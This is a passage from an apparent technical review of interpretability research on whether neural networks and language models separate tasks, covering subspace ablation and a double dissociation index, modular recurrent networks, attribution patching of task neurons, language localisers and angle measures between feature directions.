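Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, using either softplus or tanh. Both kinds were over 95% accurate on every task, so a difference in ability cannot explain the results. They froze the network's weights, recorded its activations for Anti and DM1, and trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the correct Anti output from the first block, and the other had to produce the correct DM1 output from the second.

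This training makes each block sufficient for its task, but the loss doesn't require a block to exclude information about the other task. However, Saha and colleagues did favour separation when choosing the final map, because they saved versions of Q during training and kept the one that scored highest on an approximate measure of dissociation. They also started the search from the units' fractional task variance and each linear map from a trained rotation.

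To remove a block, they apply Q to the network's activations at every time step, set the block's coordinates to zero, and convert back with the inverse of Q before the network continues. They then measure accuracy on 500 new trials of each task. Because the block is removed at every step, the network cannot rebuild the missing activity from one step to the next.

### The double dissociation index

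Saha and colleagues summarise the four changes in accuracy as a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks the two lesions target, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the tasks they are meant to spare. Suppose one lesion lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on DM1, while the other lowers it by 50 on DM1 and 5 on Anti. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

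Two lesions with a positive index always meet Shallice's criterion, which requires each damaged network to outperform the other on one task. But lesions can also meet the criterion with an index of 0. If the second lesion lowered accuracy by 20 points on DM1 and 30 on Anti, each network would still outperform the other on one task, but the index would be 0 because the larger side effect (0.30) would exceed the smaller target drop (0.20). Plaut's two lesions also met the criterion, but their index is only 0.15.

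The same index value can occur with side effects of different sizes. A score of 0.40 could come from target drops of 0.40 with no side effects, or from target drops of 0.80 with side effects of 0.40. The maximum score also depends on the tasks, because accuracy can usually fall only to chance. The four drops are therefore worth reporting alongside the index.

For Anti and DM1, which have no computational steps in common, the results were:

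| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute fractional task variance | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Units with an absolute score above 0.5 | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI after rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, whole units were enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, removing the units most specialised for one task harmed the other tasks at least as much as that one. A trained reordering, which could search for better sets of units, reached only 0.08. The rotation and the linear map both produced a clear double dissociation, so the tanh networks did separate the tasks, though not into specialised units.

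Saha and colleagues report the best linear scores from all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried, so these scores are somewhat optimistic. The linear scores also come from one pair of tasks, chosen because the tasks share no steps. The tanh scores of 0.37 and 0.47 are consistent with substantial side effects or incomplete removal of the target task.

### Motion and colour

A second experiment used a task in which tasks share more of their input. The network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a context signal tells it which to judge. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on it. Neither reordering nor rotation separated the two judgements, whatever the size of the blocks, but a linear map did:

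| | Correct on motion | Correct on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block removed | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block removed | 85% | 56% |
| Residual block removed | 72% | 72% |

The index for these averages is about 0.28. The highest possible value is about 0.37, because there are only two possible answers and chance is therefore 50%. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion almost to chance and lowered accuracy on colour by only about 4 points. Removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both judgements by about 15 points. The network therefore had a separable part for each judgement and another part that both needed.

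The same networks show that correlation and angles can be misleading. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. The two directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance and were almost at right angles. However, ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Both directions carried information about the evidence, but the networks could perform the tasks without them, perhaps because the same information was present elsewhere.

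### Could a trained map create the separation?

The matrix Q for 256 units has 65,536 entries, so a search might find a way to separate almost anything. This risk is limited because training Q does not alter the network, and removing a block only subtracts part of the network's existing activity. If that subtraction ruins performance on one task but not the other, the network does respond to it selectively. It is still unclear whether a sufficiently flexible search could find such a subtraction for any two tasks. If it could, finding one would reveal little about how the network is organised.

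Saha and colleagues checked this with two pairs of tasks that share steps. The first paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, which requires the same comparison plus memory. The second paired DM1 with a version in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the best linear settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The search therefore fails when the tasks depend on the same computation, as we would expect from the shared motifs.

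They also tested the maps for the motion and colour networks against two controls. The trained maps in this comparison had an average index of 0.261. For each one, they generated 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching but different orientations, and these averaged 0.0009. This control is fairly easy to pass, since few random blocks are likely to contain what a task needs. For a more demanding control, they shuffled the correct answers and retrained the maps, which gave the search the same freedom but no real relationship to find. Those maps averaged 0.010, and none matched the original map for its network.

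Together, the controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the double dissociations. They do not rule out that other pairs of blocks would pass the same test, so the result is stronger evidence that the tasks can be separated than it is for any particular account of where each task is located.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues extended the method to larger trained models but used a different kind of test. For vision models, they repainted photographs in many artistic styles and trained one block to represent versions of the same scene similarly, and another to represent images in the same style similarly. They then checked which images were closest to each other in each block.

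In Swin-Base, an image classifier, reordering the units barely separated style from content. After a linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5.3 times as often as those in the style block. After a rotation, the ratios were 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content. The method largely failed in the ResNets, a family of image models, where both ratios stayed below 1.3 after a linear map.

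For language models, one block represented grammar and the other meaning. The score was 0 if the blocks were equally good at finding a matching sentence and 1 if only the intended block could find one. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, both scores were 0.00 after reordering. They rose to 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning after a rotation, and to 0.95 and 0.79 after a linear map.

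Two controls suggest that the method found real structure in the images. The ratios for Swin-Base fell to about 1 when the labels were randomly shuffled. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, since the content determines the digit. But some of the linear maps for images had condition numbers around 10,000. In two dimensions, a map needs a condition number that high only to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart.

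The abstract says that content and style, and grammar and meaning, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on these models measured retrieval. Saha and colleagues did not remove the content block and check whether the model became worse at recognising objects but could still judge textures, though they propose this as a next step. The results show that a linear map can sort the information into separate subspaces, but not whether the models' abilities would survive the loss of one subspace. Testing that requires damaging the models themselves, as in experiments that remove neurons from language models.

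### Separate wiring

Researchers can also build separation into a network's connections and test whether its functions separate too. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) varied structural modularity, the degree to which connections fall within groups of units instead of between them. They then measured functional modularity, the degree to which the groups do different jobs.

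Their network has two modules, each a small recurrent network. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and receives a picture of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer is one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit otherwise. Each module can therefore specialise completely in its own digit, as long as it sends the other module one bit of information indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

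All the neurons within a module are connected, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist. Béna and Goodman measure structural modularity with a standard index, Q (unrelated to the matrix above). For two equal modules, it is the share of connections that lie within modules, 1/(1 + p), minus the half that would lie there by chance:

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

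Q is 0 if the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. At Q = 0.4, 90% of all connections are within modules, but about 69 connections still run in each direction between the two.

### Three measures of specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways after training. In the probing test, they trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity. In the ablation test, they trained a classifier on both modules together, then masked one module and measured how much accuracy fell for each digit. In the correlation test, they measured how much more similar a module's activity was when two inputs shared one digit.

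They rescaled each result so that 0 meant no link between a module and a digit, and 1 meant a perfect link. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's is

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2,

where F₀ and F₁ are the values for the two modules. For example, suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.4. If the other module shows the reverse pattern, F is also 0.4. Each module then knows its own digit well, but knows much more about the other digit than whether it is odd or even.

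All three measures gave the same general result. Specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules remained. With 90% of the connections lying within modules, the modules still did not have separate functions.

The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were more independent, because they all measure information in the modules' activity. Even the ablation test measures the accuracy of a newly trained classifier, not the network's own answers. A module may receive information about the other digit and never use it, in which case the network would be more functionally separate than the scores suggest.

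The measures can also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output and the more confident one gave the answer, one module often made the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so the network scored low on specialisation even though its modules had different roles.

### What made the modules specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs and the size of the network. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections to each other. If both modules could see both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared when a module became too small to identify both digits by itself.

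Scarcity can make features share dimensions, as in superposition, and also reduce duplication between modules, possibly in the same network. In Béna and Goodman's networks, overlap means that both modules do the same work, and a small network lacks the capacity for this duplication.

Specialisation also changed while the network was processing an input. In networks with well-connected modules, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. It kept falling if the pictures were noisy, so that each time step brought new information. When only one digit had appeared, the module whose own digit was not yet visible began to specialise in the other one. A lesion test or an overlap measurement may therefore give a different result if it is repeated a few time steps later.

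Béna and Goodman used small networks and looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built. A function spread across both modules could still be separable along mixed directions, as functions were across the units of the tanh networks, but none of their three measures would detect that separability.

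## Removing task neurons from language models

Language models have far too many units to test one at a time, as researchers can in a small recurrent network. Qwen2.5-32B, a moderately sized open model, has about 1.8 million neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Researchers therefore estimate the importance of all the neurons at once, then remove the highest-ranked ones together.

### Paired inputs and attribution patching

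The estimate starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and require different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both inputs and records every neuron's activation. The researcher also chooses a measure of the model's answer, L, such as its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

Activation patching could measure each neuron's effect on L directly, but it takes a separate run for each neuron. Attribution patching approximates all of these effects with

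attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The gradient, ∂L/∂zᵢ, is the rate at which L changes when the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so swapping its activation should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.3. A neuron that detects the plural but does not influence the verb has a gradient of 0, so it scores 0.

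The approximation can fail because it uses the gradient at only one point. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative, swapping it would lower L by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the neuron's score is 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over five points on a path from the alternative input to the original. If the activation rises evenly along this path, its values at the five points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

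A neuron that is equally active on both inputs in a pair scores zero, however much the model depends on it, so the choice of pairs determines which function the scores measure. One of Li and Subramani's data sets is ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Both inputs in each pair contain the same question, and only the order of the answer options differs. Neurons that hold the relevant scientific knowledge may respond identically to both inputs and score close to zero, while neurons that track which letter belongs to the right option score highly. The "ARC neurons" may therefore be more involved in choosing a letter than in recalling scientific knowledge.

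### Reading a source-by-target matrix

After adding up the scores over many pairs, the researcher takes the highest-scoring units for each task and measures how many of them two tasks share. Then comes the causal test, in which the researcher ablates the units of one task, the source, and measures accuracy on another, the target. The results form a matrix. This one contains invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

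| Units removed | Grammar test | Arithmetic test | Physics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar units | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic units | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Physics units | 2 | 4 | 30 |

Grammar and arithmetic form a double dissociation, because removing either task's units mainly harms that task. Arithmetic and physics are separate in only one direction. Removing the physics units does little harm to arithmetic, but removing the arithmetic units greatly harms physics, perhaps because some physics questions involve calculation. The six off-diagonal cells average only 5.3 points, which hides this dependence. Large losses across a row would suggest that every task needs those units, while large losses down a column would suggest a task that is easily disrupted, whichever units are removed.

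### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. It used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 tasks about physical objects and 9 about people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain, although many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and, on average, answered between 81% and 85% of the pairs in each domain correctly.

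For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which gave sets of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. Two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their selected neurons (an average Jaccard index of 12.9%), while two tasks in different domains shared about 6% (an average Jaccard index of 3.0%). When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

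Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%. The overlap across domains is low compared with the overlap within them, but it is about 60 times the level expected from uniform sampling. The selected neurons were concentrated in the middle and later layers, which raises the level expected by chance. Even if they all came from a tenth of the layers, though, that level would be only about 0.5%. Han and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the domain labels. This test shows that tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains do, but not that the domains have separate neurons.

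The causal test ran the target task while replacing the activations of the source task's neurons with their values on an alternative version of the same target problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. These averages exclude cases where the source and target were the same task, so the within-domain loss measures the effect of one task's neurons on a different task.

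| Domain | Neurons and test both from this domain | Neurons from this domain, tests from others | Neurons from others, tests from this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average within-domain loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning. That domain's 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain cells, and many of them are similar, such as adding two numbers in digits and adding them in words. Giving each domain equal weight reduces the average loss to 19.1 points.

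The evidence for independence is strongest for language, since removing its neurons hardly affected reasoning and removing the reasoning neurons hardly affected language. The evidence is weak for social reasoning, where losses within the domain were not significantly larger than losses across domains in either direction. If we apply the double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues to these averages, language and formal reasoning score about 0.17, while physical and social reasoning score about 0.04.

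### More neurons, and other ways to remove them

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The overlap figures below are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B and give each domain equal weight.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Loss within domains | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
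| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The separation is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores. But removing only those neurons lowers performance on the target domain by less than 20 points in this model, so most of the ability survives. Eliminating it would require removing more neurons, and removing 5% of neurons lowers performance on the other domains by almost 17 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence that removing neurons can selectively damage an ability than that it can eliminate one without harming others.

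The size of the loss also depends on the replacement value. Han and colleagues compared their swap with setting the same neurons to their average or to zero, again in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the loss within the domain, followed by the loss in other domains:

| Domain | Swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
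| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Han and colleagues prefer the swap because zeros and averages can create activations that never occur in normal use. However, the swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing information. If activations from a question about an iron chain in a pool replace those from a question about a rubber duck in a bath, the neurons now favour "sinks". The swap is therefore a good test of whether the neurons influence the answer, but not of whether the model needs them. The results for averages and zeros suggest that it mostly does not. Setting one physical task's neurons to their averages lowered scores on the other physical tasks by only 1.8 points, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information or compensated for the loss.

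The swap can also make tasks look more separate than they are. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of the target problem keeps its value after the swap, so it can't cause a loss even if the target task depends on it. The tests with averages and zeros do change such neurons, and they still caused losses of less than a point in other domains, which partly answers this concern. However, attribution patching had already excluded most neurons that are equally active on both inputs, so none of the three tests removed the neurons that all tasks might need.

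Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car affects its elasticity. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's explanation was correct but contained grammatical errors. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, the answer was fluent but wrong, claiming for instance that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This example illustrates the pattern well, but it covers only one question.

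### Wording, answers and ability

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so shared neurons might reflect shared vocabulary instead of shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains. The best of four text measures was SBERT, which represents the meaning of whole sentences. It scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap on the same index. Qwen's own input representations of words scored 0.04.

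They then used regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicted neuron overlap beyond the effect of similar wording. It did in every case, but the domain coefficient was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning and between 0.38 and 0.47 when they used cruder measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain much, though apparently not all, of the difference between domains.

As another control, Han and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It answered 77% of the language pairs correctly, but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6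 and was only borderline significant. The data and procedure therefore do not produce four clear clusters in every model. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning ability caused the difference.

Neither control fully accounts for task format. Han and colleagues computed attribution scores at the last position before the answer, and their measures of wording used only the prompts. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that help to produce one number rather than another could appear on all the arithmetic lists without taking part in the calculation. Seven of the nine physical tasks also include two labelled examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar format. This may be partly why the physical tasks had the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%. Tasks that cross domain and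 format, such as arithmetic with yes-or-no answers and social questions with numerical ones, would help to separate the effects of the two.

Han and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that networks can develop specialised neurons without any pressure to save energy, since nothing in the models' training penalises activity. They suggest interference is the cause. A model that predicts the end of a detective novel may have to track motives and bullet trajectories at once, and it might confuse them if the same neurons encoded both. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, the preference for separate neurons came entirely from an energy penalty. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct because it varied neither interference nor the pressure to save energy. It also used a weaker standard of separation than the theory, in which a code is modular only if no neuron depends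 on more than one source.

### Heads and blocks compared with neurons

Li and Subramani tested whether the units found in this way are consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the easy and hard sets of ARC questions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and indirect object identification. The last task requires the model to complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo".

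They ran most of their analyses with two kinds of unit. One was the component, meaning an attention head or an entire feed-forward block, of which the models have between 234 and 1,188. The other was the single neuron, of which they have between about 230,000 and 350,000. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

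Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, that example contributes 0.875.

To measure specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the loss of accuracy on task A after the removal of task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B.

In the matrix, this is the diagonal cell in A's column minus the average of the column's other cells. For physics in the invented example, it is 30 − (3 + 20)/2 = 18.5 points.

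Li and Subramani also measured necessity, which is the additional loss from removing the task's circuit instead of a random one of the same size and composition, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. They repeated these measurements with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
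|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, units set to zero | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, units set to average | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

When circuits are built from components, the same units recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Removing a task's own circuit does far more harm than removing another task's when the circuits are built from neurons, although few of those neurons recur across examples.

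A specificity gap near zero can mean that both circuits are essential or that neither matters. The necessity scores help distinguish these cases. The EAP-IG components were important for most tasks, so their gap of 0.7 mainly reflects general damage. The RelP components did little more harm than random ones, which limits how large their gap could be.

### Why the component circuits overlap

Circuits can overlap almost automatically when their units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 feed-forward blocks, so a 10% circuit contains up to 24 components. EAP-IG scored the blocks so highly that they made up over 90% of the circuits. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. Each block contains more than 9,000 neurons, and removing nearly all the blocks would disable the model for almost any purpose.

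In the larger Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 blocks and three heads). One head directed most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition problems and the names in the sentences about Bilbo and Frodo. These components seem to have general roles, but Li and Subramani did not investigate what the 14 blocks contribute.

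Earlier researchers sometimes interpreted shared components as evidence of a shared method. For example, Merullo and others (2024) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Li and Subramani point out that this inference requires a comparison with unrelated tasks, since two tasks may share a component only because every task needs it.

Li and Subramani tested whether the unshared components were more specific by splitting each pair of component circuits into a shared core and two task-only parts, then removing one part at a time. They used only components that appeared in every example's circuit. For every task except addition, removing the shared core caused the greatest loss, and removing the components found only in the target task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as the target, or more. Removing addition's task-only components eliminated 95%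 of its accuracy and 25% of the other tasks' accuracy. Subtracting the overlap therefore does not generally isolate components that serve only one task. Li and Subramani suggest that the remaining components are either noise from the attribution method or parts that matter for the task only in combination with others.

Measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore reduced overlap more than changing the task did, partly because EAP-IG favoured blocks more strongly than RelP. For neurons, the order was reversed, with an index of 0.16 between methods for the same task and an average of at most 0.12 between tasks. Low overlap between circuits found with different methods is therefore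 not evidence that two tasks are separate.

### What the specific neurons leave unexplained

The specificity gap was 29.4 points, but a circuit can be highly specific by this measure and still have large side effects on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the multiple-choice tasks lost between 55% and 72% of their accuracy when their own neurons were removed. These tasks and addition lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy on average when another task's neurons were removed.

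Some of these side effects come from related tasks. The neuron circuits for easy and hard ARC questions had a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19. Because the gap averages over all other tasks, it counts the damage to hard ARC questions from removing the easy ARC circuit as unrelated. Reporting the full matrix would avoid this problem.

The circuits also differed greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard ARC questions contained about 170 neurons, and the circuit for colour questions contained about 6,900. Li and Subramani matched the random controls to circuit size when they measured necessity, but the specificity gap compares circuits of different sizes. A large circuit can therefore appear specific because removing more neurons does more damage. The ARC circuit, however, had a strong effect despite its small size.

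Low reuse also makes it unclear which neurons count as a task's neurons. Removing the neurons that recur in indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples also had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Researchers who removed only the recurring units might therefore see no harm to other tasks and mistake this for independence, even though the original task was not harmed either.

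Removing autoencoder features was otherwise no more selective than removing neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of that improvement came from addition. The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, which makes them easier to inspect.

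High reuse doesn't necessarily mean that a mechanism is mature, either. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits during the training of OLMo-2-1B, another small model, and found that reuse peaked early and then declined. For most of that time, the model's accuracy on most of the tasks was close to chance.

### Language as a whole

Several studies have tested the division between language and other abilities more broadly. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed the localiser, a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the invented words. The units were the entries of the residual stream after each layer, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.

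Across ten models, removing even 0.125% of the units, selected with a language localiser, greatly reduced performance on three language benchmarks (an effect of 0.8 standard deviations). Removing the same number of random units had a small effect (0.1). With 1% of the selected units removed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and one of them produced "foolfoolfoolfool". Localisers for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other minds were less successful, as removing the units they selected had a specific effect in only three models for reasoning and four for other minds.

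The collapse of the models' output shows that the units are important for producing text, but it also makes other abilities hard to test. A model that can only write "foolfoolfoolfool" will fail an arithmetic question whether or not it can still calculate. The localiser alone therefore cannot establish that language is independent of reasoning.

Han and colleagues found language neurons with almost no effect on reasoning, although their reasoning questions were largely in English. The two groups compared different inputs to find language neurons and so tested different things under the name of language, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Sentences differ from invented words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so a localiser that compares them can select units that any English prompt requires. A pair such as "key" and "keys" isolates a single grammatical distinction,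 and a model can lose track of singular and plural without losing the meaning of a question.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, compared circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar and word formation, with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues say the study found some degree of separation, but object that its functional category combines abilities that depend on different brain networks. If those abilities also use different neurons in language models, functional circuits will overlap little with one another, and comparing averages for the two broad categories could miss these finer divisions.

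Separation can also appear within language, between different kinds of grammar. Sankaranarayanan et al. (2024), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, had models judge sentences from artificial grammars. Some grammars had hierarchical rules, which depend on how phrases nest, and others had linear rules, which depend on word order. Attribution patching identified distinct components for the two kinds of grammar, and ablating each set selectively reduced accuracy on the corresponding kind.

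### Unit size, tasks and methods

The experiments on single neurons broadly agree that, in both large and small models, closely related tasks share more neurons than unrelated ones, and that removing the neurons selected for a task harms that task or its relatives more than other tasks. The sharpest disagreement is between experiments on neurons and experiments on components, and the size of the unit removed explains most of it. Li and Subramani kept the models, tasks and attribution method the same and changed only the unit, and the specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. A feed-forward block can contain separate neurons for addition and for science questions, so removing the block removes both.

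Removing neurons reduced performance on unrelated tasks much more in Li and Subramani's experiments than in those of Han and colleagues, and this difference is harder to explain. Half of Li and Subramani's tasks are multiple-choice questions, which require some of the same steps whatever their subject. Their neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B also contained almost 1% of the model's neurons on average, about ten times the share that Han and colleagues removed. But when Han and colleagues removed 1%, accuracy in other domains still fell by only 6.2 points.

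The two studies also differ in replacement value and model size. Han and colleagues used the swap, which leaves a neuron unchanged if its activation is the same on both inputs, while Li and Subramani set every selected neuron to zero. A model with 32 billion parameters may have more spare neurons than one with 2.6 billion, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that the conflict between consistency and specificity might disappear in larger models. Han and colleagues' results do not show whether it does, because they did not measure how often the same neurons recur across the examples of a task.

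## Angles between directions and the side effects of steering

A list of neurons is a poor description of a feature whose direction mixes many neurons, so researchers usually measure the angles between such features' directions. They also steer the network along these directions and observe which behaviours change. Steering experiments show that angles are an unreliable guide to whether two directions have separate effects, although many people expect directions at right angles to have them.

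### Cosines, principal angles and chance

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but 0.016 in 4,096, a common width for a language model. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore no evidence that training has separated two concepts. The chance level can be higher for directions computed from real activations, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, if two directions are random within the same 50 dimensions, the typical size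 of their cosine is about 0.14.

Comparing two subspaces requires several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For example, a floor and a board that rises from it at 60 degrees share the line where they meet, so the first principal angle is 0 degrees and the second is 60. A common measure of subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles, which is (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625 here.

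The expected overlap of two random subspaces is the dimension of the larger one divided by d. For two planes in three dimensions this is 2/3, slightly more than the overlap between the floor and the board. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.0005 for two planes and 0.24 for two subspaces with 1,000 dimensions each. As with the Jaccard index, an overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of what is being compared.

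### The choice of inner product

Angles also depend on how we measure them. The last layer of a language model has a list of weights for each token, called its unembedding vector, and scores the token by taking the dot product of this vector with the final activation. A concept's direction in the space of unembedding vectors is the difference between the vectors of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

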